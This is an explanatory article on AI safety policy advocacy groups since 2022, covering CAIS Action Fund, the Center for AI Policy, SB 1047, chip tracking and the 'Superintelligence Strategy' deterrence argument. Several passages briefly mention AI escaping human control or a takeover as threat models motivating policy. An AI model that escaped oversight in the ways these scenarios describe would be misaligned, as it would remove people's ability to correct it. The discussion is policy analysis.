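# AI safety policy advocacy organizations since 2022

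## How AI safety moved from research into lobbying

AI safety advocacy groups try to get governments or companies to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They care most about catastrophic risk, which means mass harm, up to human extinction, from misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Most of them try to influence the US Congress, and most started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For about twenty years before then, people who worried about these risks mainly wrote papers, and many of them thought that lobbying could do more harm than good.

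### The field before ChatGPT

The oldest organizations were research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now in Berkeley, was founded in 2000, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, came closest to campaigning, organizing open letters and pressing the European Union over its AI Act. An "AI governance" community grew around these institutes and studied the laws, norms and institutions that might keep advanced AI safe.

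The AI governance field was tiny in early 2022. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview from that time, roughly estimated it at 60 people, counting only those with a longtermist motive, meaning concern for AI's effects on the very distant future. The overview described their work as a chain in which strategy research looks for good high-level goals, tactics research looks for plans to reach them, policy development turns the plans into precise requests, and advocacy takes the requests to officials.

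In spring 2023, Akash, then at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity in San Francisco, asked others in AI governance for advice on approaching Congress. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, reports that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer and that one prominent figure told him not to try. In the comments, a reader recalled someone who had been gaining influence inside government but quit to do research because the community had so little to ask the government for.

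Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In a 2020 post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser explained why the funder had no legislative programme. He argued that tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether reaching a goal would help or hurt, which added to the usual doubt about whether anyone could reach it.

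In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing roughly nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each. A funder who reasons this way will prefer research, scholarships and career advice, which look useful under almost any policy. Muehlhauser added that there were too few people with the right interests and skills to spend the money on.

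Open Philanthropy also paid to train and place policy fellows. It gave the Horizon Institute for Public Service its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, summarizing a Politico investigation. Formally, fellows work for their host offices and do not lobby.

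### Why it avoided open lobbying

Unlike failed research, which usually just wastes effort, failed advocacy can leave things worse than before. In *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, Tristan Williams (2025) estimates that full repeals of federal laws average fewer than one per Congress, so a poorly designed first AI statute could bind regulators for decades. He also describes the fear that if one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may reject it, as happened with climate change.

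Williams, who worked at a lobbying group that closed in 2025, thinks funders took these fears too far, because lawmakers can write an expiry date into a bill and AI was going to enter politics with or without safety advocates. The first argument is stronger than the second, since advocates could still make AI partisan sooner than it would otherwise become. Open Philanthropy's leaders still treat this as a danger. In their 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list keeping the work bipartisan among their guiding principles.

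Embarrassment was also a factor. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from late 2023, that for about five years governance people had been the most vocal in favor of saying less about extinction in public, because they feared looking like clowns and spoiling later chances. The other speaker, who worked in Washington, had heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously for raising the subject.

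The reticence extended to the idea of slowing AI down. On 22 December, Katja Grace (2022) wrote in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" it. They argued that careful countries and companies would lose a race to reckless ones, that regulators would not understand the technology, and that agitation would damage useful relationships with the AI companies. Grace found it odd that people who would attempt the hardest technical problems regarded ordinary political persuasion as hopeless.

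The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken an interest in effective altruism as a student, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported, and had already built the kind of political operation in Washington that AI safety people avoided. He and his brother set up a nonprofit, Guarding Against Pandemics, and an affiliated election fund that received $27 million from him, according to TIME. The operation had gone badly even before FTX collapsed. Carrick Flynn, the first effective altruist to run for Congress, lost an Oregon primary in 2022 after heavy, expensive advertising. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

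After the fraud came out, a link to EA became a liability in policy work. Some people played down their links, but Habryka concluded that the public now had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. Reporters agreed with him. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes an anonymous biosecurity researcher who had described EA-linked funders to Politico as "an epic infiltration". Working quietly through fellowships had seemed safer than lobbying, but it became a political story itself.

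### The events of 2023

ChatGPT made officials more interested in hearing about AI safety. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no major lab stopped training such systems.

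On 30 May CAIS released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was probably possible because it contained no specific demands of them. Akash, who had helped draft it, had expected little from another open letter. He later estimated that his work on the statement mattered more than a hundred times as much as many other things he had done.

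Habryka said in a dialogue that he thought the public letters were what moved policy, and that people could have spoken up at least a year earlier, perhaps as early as 2015. The other speaker doubted that anyone could have done so before ChatGPT without the ridicule people feared, and neither view was tested. Akash found staffers surprisingly open to talk of extinction, but he met them in May and June 2023, after GPT-4, so his experience doesn't show how they would have responded in 2021.

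On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* also lists Senator Josh Hawley's principles for regulating AI in June, President Biden's executive order in October, and nine "AI Insight Forums" that four senators from both parties hosted late in the year. Not everyone saw this as progress. "Congress has been talking about [AI] harms forever," the former House staffer Anna Lenhart said in the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023).

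Officials now wanted proposals, and the governance community began to supply them. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since his earlier doubts and listed goals he tentatively expected to help, including licensing of advanced AI. These ideas had not yet been drafted as legislation.

Three new groups began advocating for AI safety policy between May and August 2023. PauseAI organized protests from the Netherlands, the Center for AI Policy worked on an AI licensing bill to put before Congress, and the AI Policy Institute published opinion polls.

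### What each legal form may do

A 501(c)(3) is a US charity whose donations are tax-deductible. It may not support or oppose candidates, and its lobbying is limited. Charities that opt for a fixed formula may spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying and a smaller share of anything above that, up to $1 million a year. Only attempts to influence specific legislation count toward these limits, so a charity can explain AI risk to a congressional office or answer a federal agency's request for comment without using any of its allowance.

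A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes, and Williams notes that foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already set aside for charity) and employers' matching programmes often cannot give to a 501(c)(4). He estimates, very roughly, that 38% of American giving goes through those channels. Groups that can manage the paperwork therefore run both a charity for research and education and a sister 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

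A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so money that passes through one to a super PAC can be hard to trace. Opponents of AI regulation also use super PACs. Leading the Future, a network of them with money from AI investors, launched in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

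Two public records show a group's size. Nonprofits of both kinds file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which lists income, spending, the number of employees and the pay of the top staff. It can appear nearly a year after the period it covers, so it may be out of date for groups that double in size or shut down within months. The other record is the quarterly lobbying disclosure, which a group must file with Congress once its federal lobbying passes a modest threshold. It lists lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, the bills and issues concerned, and the lobbyists' names. It mostly excludes spending on polls, advertisements and appeals to the public, so a large organization may report a small figure. Outside lobbying firms report the same payments in their own filings, so adding the two sets of reports together counts the money twice.

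### A meeting with congressional staff

Lobbyists spend most of their time with staff. Akash got 50 to 70 meetings by cold email, most of them with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. The meetings led to introductions to two members of Congress.

He would introduce CAIS, cite the extinction statement once it had been published, describe the rules he had in mind and take questions. Some staffers asked about extinction, and others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate without losing to China. Advocates bring printed material because staffers have so little time for the subject. Williams cites an estimate that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Torres shares a typical set of printouts in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*. It consists of a four-page briefing to leave behind,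 with polling, quotations from chief executives and incidents of AI misbehaviour, and a one-page cheat sheet for the advocate's own use.

Many staffers asked Akash for draft legislation, and he had none. Such requests explain the appeal of model legislation, which is a complete draft bill that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. About one office in ten told him that its member might introduce an AI bill or take a central part in someone else's. By the end of the trip he counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill. He thought finding them was most of the trip's value. This is his own assessment, and he notes that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't say when a visitor has wasted their time.

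He rarely dwelt on loss of control or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He mentioned them as part of a longer list of threats, and later wished he had emphasized them more. Advocates still disagree about how frankly to discuss them.

His audience was also unusually easy, with few fixed opinions and many basic questions. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that demand for neutral experts has since shrunk, and that advising on AI now resembles any other lobbying, where advisers face rival pitches and need allies. But the subject has become more familiar. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 sitting members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), up from a handful in early 2023.

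### Foundings and closures since 2022

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted 45 organizations doing non-technical AI safety work, including research, policy and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. Growth sped up around 2023, though steady linear growth since 2010 also fits the data well.

Two active groups, FLI and Encode, predate the timeline. Encode began in 2020 as a student organization called Encode Justice. For three of the 2025 entries, the date is the year *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* described the group as already operating and seeking funding.

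| Date | Group | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | Starts as a research charity |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Receives funding for its first fellows |
| May 2023 | PauseAI | Starts in the Netherlands |
| Mid-2023 | Center for AI Policy | Starts in Washington |
| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Launches with opinion polls |
| 2023 | CAIS Action Fund | Starts as the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety |
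| 2023 | ControlAI | Starts in London |
| Winter 2023–24 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Starts in Washington |
| 2024 | The Midas Project | Starts as a watchdog on AI companies |
| April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute | Closes |
| 2025 | Center for AI Policy | Closes for lack of funds |
| By 2025 | AI Policy Network | Active |
| By 2025 | Secure AI Project | Active |
| By 2025 | PauseAI US | Active |
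| August 2025 | Leading the Future | Launches to oppose AI regulation in elections |
| November 2025 | Public First | Launches to back candidates who favour AI safeguards |

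## CAIS Action Fund: the lobbying affiliate of a research center

Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, co-founded and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco charity that published the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, soon after the statement, CAIS created a second organization to lobby, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's federal lobbying registration took effect that September. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, lists two employees and about $719,000 in revenue for the fund's first year.

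Tax law probably explains most of the decision. Sponsoring a bill counts toward a charity's lobbying limit, but the Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4), has no such limit. CAIS could keep accepting tax-deductible gifts for research while the Action Fund raised its own money to work on legislation.

The Action Fund and the charity still share a web domain, and the Action Fund's main policy ideas come from a paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. In 2024 the Action Fund was giving reporters the charity's press address. But it has its own tax number and files its own tax returns and lobbying reports. As of November 2026, its *Action Fund Team* page listed one person, executive director Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress.

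### Sponsoring SB 1047

The Action Fund's first big campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that wants it passed. Sponsors typically help draft the text, find witnesses, collect letters of support and advise the legislator on amendments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors for SB 1047: the Action Fund, the student-founded group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits them with much of the bill's detail and support.

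The bill put duties on the developers of very large models and on the cloud companies that rent out computing power to train them. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. They would also have had to assess a model's risks before using or releasing it. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that the bill did not set up a licensing system or ban any model for its size alone. It prohibited use only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

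Industry associations still opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

Two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, did so in California. They sponsored SB 53, a narrower bill that followed in 2025, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Action Fund was not a sponsor. All six statements that it lists on its website for 2025 and 2026 are about national policy.

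The veto may not be the main reason for this change. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* page mentions launch events in Washington in July 2024, two months before Newsom's decision. By early 2025 Republicans also held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so a group known for supporting a California Democrat's bill had good reason to look for a different issue.

### The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy"

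The CAIS Action Fund chose to present its work as a matter of national security. In its 2023 tax filing, it gave its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. It now describes its mission as maintaining US leadership in AI and protecting against national security threats, and its list of policy priorities doesn't mention extinction. A congressional office with no interest in runaway AI may still take a meeting about smuggled chips, because Congress already has committees, staff and money for national security, and members of both parties compete to look serious about China.

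Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, made the intellectual case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They name three dangers: a rival state that uses AI to dominate the others, terrorists who use it to make weapons, and AI that escapes human control. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They also reject a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would detect it and act against it.

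Their concern about losing control focuses on AI that does AI research. They imagine a system that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. If these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They consider loss of control the default result of running this research at full speed, yet they expect governments in a race to accept a double-digit percentage chance of it. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

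The paper's main proposal is deterrence. A state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it will either lose control of the system or be able to dominate them with it. The rivals therefore have a strong motive to stop the project, and the authors think they could do so by recruiting insiders, corrupting a training run, attacking a data center's power or cooling, or, as a last resort, bombing it. Burying the data center would make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. A government that understands this should expect sabotage and hold back. The authors call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already exists.

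Terrorists are harder to deter, so "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licenses, inspections and records of every resale. Companies would guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough to stop terrorists, but not a superpower. The third part, competitiveness, includes making chips in the United States in case China invades Taiwan, securing the supply of drones and admitting more foreign AI scientists.

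*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy overall but raises the main objection to the deterrence argument, which is that threats of sabotage can escalate into military conflict. If AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down.

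Hendrycks and colleagues accept the last point, since they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They reply that governments can manage the danger of escalation as they managed nuclear weapons. In their view, rivals should agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying up to military strikes, so that neither mistakes a hack for the start of a war. Rivals should also improve their cyberweapons to make missiles unnecessary, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

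This is a reasonable answer to the risk of misunderstanding, but it works less well against the problem of hardened projects. The proposal is for states to agree not to fortify their data centers. However, companies have commercial reasons to keep thieves out, and much of what stops a thief also stops a saboteur. If these measures improve security a great deal, the objection gets stronger even if no government decides to break the standoff.

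### From deterrence to chip tracking

The Action Fund adopted the paper at once. Krovi called it "a call to action" in the group's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, published on 6 March 2025. Twelve days later the group announced that it had sent the Trump administration recommendations under the same three headings. It summarized them in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

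| Part of the strategy | Aim in the paper | Requests to the administration, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Make every state expect sabotage if it tries to dominate through AI | Better intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, more reporting by developers of frontier AI |
| Nonproliferation | Keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and pariah states | Stricter chip licensing, mandatory location verification, stronger enforcement |
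| Competitiveness | Strengthen the economy and the military through AI | More domestic chip production, easier immigration for AI talent, secure drone and robotics supply chains |

The recommendations leave out the part of the deterrence argument that applies to the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns Washington against its own bid for superintelligence, but the Action Fund asked only for ways to deter other countries and talked about staying ahead in the race. That was probably a sensible way to address an administration that wanted to win. But the paper also says that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and a policy of keeping China far behind would put China at such a disadvantage.

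CAIS Action Fund went further in the same direction in April 2025, when its *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announced the group's support for a campaign by two senators, one from each party, to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The campaign fits the competitiveness part of the group's strategy but is only loosely connected to catastrophic risk.

Since then the group has focused most of its public effort on the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to check that advanced chips sold abroad are still where they are supposed to be. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group that also supports the bill.

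One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place contacts the chip, and the chip sends back an authenticated reply. A signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometers of the server. A slow reply proves little because networks add their own delays, so the servers have to be fairly close to the approved sites. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from December 2025, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. The check would require only a software update, and data centers with no outside connection could use on-site audits instead.

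The group bases its case on the scale of smuggling. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, smuggled into China in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, lacks the resources to stop the trade. Location checks would show its officers where to look. In *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, the group also asks for a registry of advanced chips and a publicly and privately funded foundation to support the bureau's enforcement.

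Critics fear that a tracking system would give hackers a way in. In *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the same chips run in American hospitals, military systems and infrastructure. The Senate bill also orders a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which the Center sees as a path to a kill switch. The Action Fund says the bill's text rules out interpreting it to require kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside approved countries.

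That answer covers the first stage of the bill better than the second. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill would make location checks mandatory within 180 days and then have the government study further measures, such as throttling a chip's performance, which it could impose within two years. Anyone who suspects that location checks are only a first step can cite the Action Fund's priorities page, which still calls for geofencing in hardware that would make chips unusable in unauthorized countries.

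The subject has brought in allies that a California safety bill was unlikely to attract. They include FDD Action and a former analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who wrote *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). It is less clear how much the bill would improve safety. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous training runs would first need to know where the chips are, and location checks would help with that. But the campaign's literature is mostly about beating China, and a bigger American lead would reduce catastrophic risk only if American companies used it to be more careful.

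### The group's requests in 2026

In 2026 the banner on the Action Fund's front page advertised a "new proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation", which is the danger that the deterrence argument is meant to address. Its most concrete request was still passage of the Chip Security Act, which it endorsed again on 2 March in its *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act*, a few weeks before a House committee was due to consider the bill. In September it signed a joint letter asking the Senate for binding federal safety standards, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That request has more in common with SB 1047 than with chip tracking. The group's reported federal lobbying spending totaled $420,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

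### What the charity's name brings

The CAIS Action Fund lists one person on its team page, and it gains a lot from its connection to CAIS. Krovi can offer congressional offices a strategy written by a well-known AI researcher and a former head of Google, and many staffers know the CAIS name from the extinction statement. A new group would need years to build such a reputation.

The drawback is that the charity becomes associated with the lobbying. Astral Codex Ten, which supported SB 1047, named the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor of the bill rather than the Action Fund. If a supporter treats the two as one organization, opponents will probably do the same, even if tax returns show they are separate.

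The charity's disputes can also create problems for the Action Fund. On 18 November 2026, the day before the AI company Anthropic went public, CAIS released a statement accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so safety lobbyists may want its help again. Hendrycks also advises Anthropic's competitor xAI, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* notes, and CAIS had hired its new president from xAI in June. Anthropic's defenders can easily cite these ties in reply, though the ties don't make the criticism wrong.

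CAIS has also taken on work closer to the Action Fund's. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) also announced the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington office that will work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. A former Navy officer who advised the defense secretary on China runs the institute, and a former acting commerce secretary is its chief operating officer. The charity has also begun recruiting online creators, musicians and Hollywood figures to build public pressure for regulation, according to Center for AI Safety's *Newsroom*. Most of this can count as research or education if CAIS stays away from particular bills. The Action Fund can still more easily ask members of Congress to vote for those bills.

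## Center for AI Policy: from volunteers to closure

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) told congressional offices plainly that advanced AI could cause human extinction and asked them to make safety rules mandatory, whereas the CAIS Action Fund came to present its work as a matter of national security. CAIP worked in Washington from June 2023 until the end of May 2025. It wrote a complete bill, grew to ten staff and closed when its money ran out. Its former director and one of his staff have published different accounts of why this happened.

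### Four volunteers in Washington

CAIP started with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Thomas Larsen was chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, was legislative director, and Jakub Kraus ran operations. Lightspeed Grants and some private donors funded them. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, an August 2023 post, they described their aim as a "stop button for AI" in the US government. They thought governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years. To do that, officials would need to know where the computing power was and have the authority to shut projects down.

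The group made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Larsen left in spring 2024, and Green-Lowe took over as executive director. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe recalls simultaneously drafting the bill, reviewing other people's bills, managing staff and recruiting. Until October 2024 he also wrote every grant application. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff over its life and reached ten only in January 2025, so the full team worked together for about five months.

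He believed CAIP was the only group that combined a 501(c)(4)'s freedom to lobby, a focus on Congress, a public demand for mandatory rules on all American developers, and a volunteer network it could claim to represent. CAIP chose Congress because a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Biden's order on AI, and because the federal government can overrule the states. CAIP also saw the permanence of federal laws as a reason to choose Congress, though that permanence worried funders.

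### How the model bill would have worked

CAIP published its model bill in April 2024 and rewrote it in April 2025. The second version, the Responsible AI Act, exempted AI built for narrow tasks and developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). A developer above that threshold would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit. If the office was satisfied, it would issue a permit to deploy the system. Otherwise it could demand more safeguards or refuse the permit.

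Some AI companies already invite outside evaluators, but the companies decide what the evaluators see. Green-Lowe writes that many evaluators get a preview version of the model and too little time, and that they have little leverage if they find something wrong. He expected that legally requiring companies to pass an audit would give evaluators that leverage. The government would also need people who could recognize a poor audit, so the bill gave the new office special powers to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them closer to market rates.

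The bill's liability rules covered harms that an audit missed. Developers, makers of add-on products and users who contributed to a catastrophe would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full damages from any one of them. A large developer could not avoid paying by blaming a small company that had built on its model and had no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks, but private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

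Under further rules, the largest data centers would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers would have to report when they sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. Government analysts would use the reports to work out who was accumulating chips and why.

The last part gave the government emergency powers over an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe had in mind a crisis lasting days or weeks. He conceded that the powers would be useless against a takeover that was over in minutes and unnecessary against one that took years. He thought that without powers agreed in advance, officials might hesitate while they looked for legal authority, or might overreact and nationalize the whole industry.

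The first version, which the blogger Zvi (2024) went through section by section in *RTFB*, had relied much more on officials. It sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, at first partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer in the second tier had to register its training plan and test the system every month, and had to stop training and report to the agency if the system scored 80% on any of a list of benchmarks. A developer in the third tier needed separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, hold the finished weights and deploy the system. Panels of three officials would score each application within 60 days. The bill left the agency to define the fourth tier. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison.

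| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Where duties begin | 10^24 training operations | $1 billion spent on training |
| First judgment of safety | Panels of officials, with a scoring system | Private auditors |
| Government's role | Decides on permits at four stages | Reviews the audit and can block deployment |
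| Emergency powers | Includes seizing model weights and a general moratorium | Sets procedures for intervention and compensates innocent parties |

Libertarian critics attacked the 2024 bill at once. Zvi quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, who called it an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read. Chilson objected to a clause that would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress had struck down if the agency changed one important threshold or penalty by 20%. Zvi, who liked the bill overall, agreed that this clause should be removed.

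He had his own objections. A company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score would earn it a permit, and the panels could favor established companies because they could weigh an applicant's reputation. He also saw no way for a dangerous model with published weights to pass, since nobody can monitor or recall a model that anyone can download.

Chilson also criticized the emergency powers. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that Chilson had exaggerated how long the powers would last, and that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

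Green-Lowe describes the 2025 rewrite as friendlier to Republicans because it relied less on bureaucracy. The rewrite still let the government veto deployment, the feature most likely to provoke the same critics. CAIP never announced a congressional sponsor for either version.

### Why not a pause, and why not easier bills?

Supporters asked why CAIP did not demand a halt to superintelligence research. Green-Lowe accepted that a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP's staff raised a ban or a pause in congressional offices, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When they talked about mandatory audits, offices invited them back to meet more senior people. Congress was barely willing to discuss even audits. In the two AI reports that Congress had spent much of the previous two years writing, Green-Lowe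 found the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, both of which dismissed the risk.

He also argued that the bill would make a later pause possible. If the government decided tomorrow to stop advanced AI research, it would not know who owned the chips or who was leasing the data centers, and it would need several months to hire experts and agree on which models counted as advanced. Through the hardware reports and the new office, it would have done much of that work beforehand. This argument restated the "stop button" idea of 2023 in milder language. CAIP said in 2025 that it was advocating the capacity for a pause, not a pause itself.

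Other people asked why CAIP did not concentrate on bills that might pass, such as more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards. CAIP did some of this. In July 2024, Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) called for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. CAIP also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills written by others. Green-Lowe thought the easier bills already had enough support to pass once Congress turned to the subject, and that CAIP could do little to hurry Congress. He thought Americans for Responsible Innovation, with its more moderate programme, was better placed to work on them. He also argued that voluntary standards would fail if a single company ignored them, and gave the example of OpenAI, which had broken its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to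 safety research.

One of his examples weakens this argument. CAIP was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, an uncontroversial bill to spend $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers. Green-Lowe was appalled that nobody else had endorsed it, because congressional offices take a lack of endorsements to mean that experts don't care. If so, easy bills were short of advocates too, and CAIP's support may have mattered more for them than for a bill with no sponsor.

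The choice between ambitious and easy bills depends largely on how much good each would do and how likely it is to pass, which nobody knows. Suppose that a strong law would do 100 units of good and has a 1% chance of passing, while a weak one would do 2 units and has a 50% chance. Each is worth one unit in expectation. If the strong law's real chance is 0.1%, it is worth a tenth as much as the weak one. At least one major donor told Green-Lowe that it compared groups in roughly this way, by how much good their laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He could not see why that counted against CAIP, whose laws were less likely to pass but would do far more good. It would count against CAIP if the donor put the chance of passing near zero.

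CAIP's answer to the low odds was that they could change suddenly. Its theory of change (its account of how its work would lead to safer AI) relied on a mass movement or, more probably, a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster bad enough to shock Congress but not bad enough to end normal government. Green-Lowe compared such a disaster to the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank banking law. He thought the AI safety movement had wasted an opening in spring 2023 because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. CAIP planned to have both ready for the next opening, which meant it might go years without results.

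### What two years of lobbying produced

By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, most of them in its second year. It had hosted 20 events and published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers, and news outlets had quoted or featured it 46 times. Its events included eight briefings for congressional staff, which reached more than 150 people, according to *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, an essay by former CAIP research fellow Tristan Williams. The briefings covered subjects staffers already cared about, such as music, education and cybersecurity, and CAIP used them to meet people who had never heard of it.

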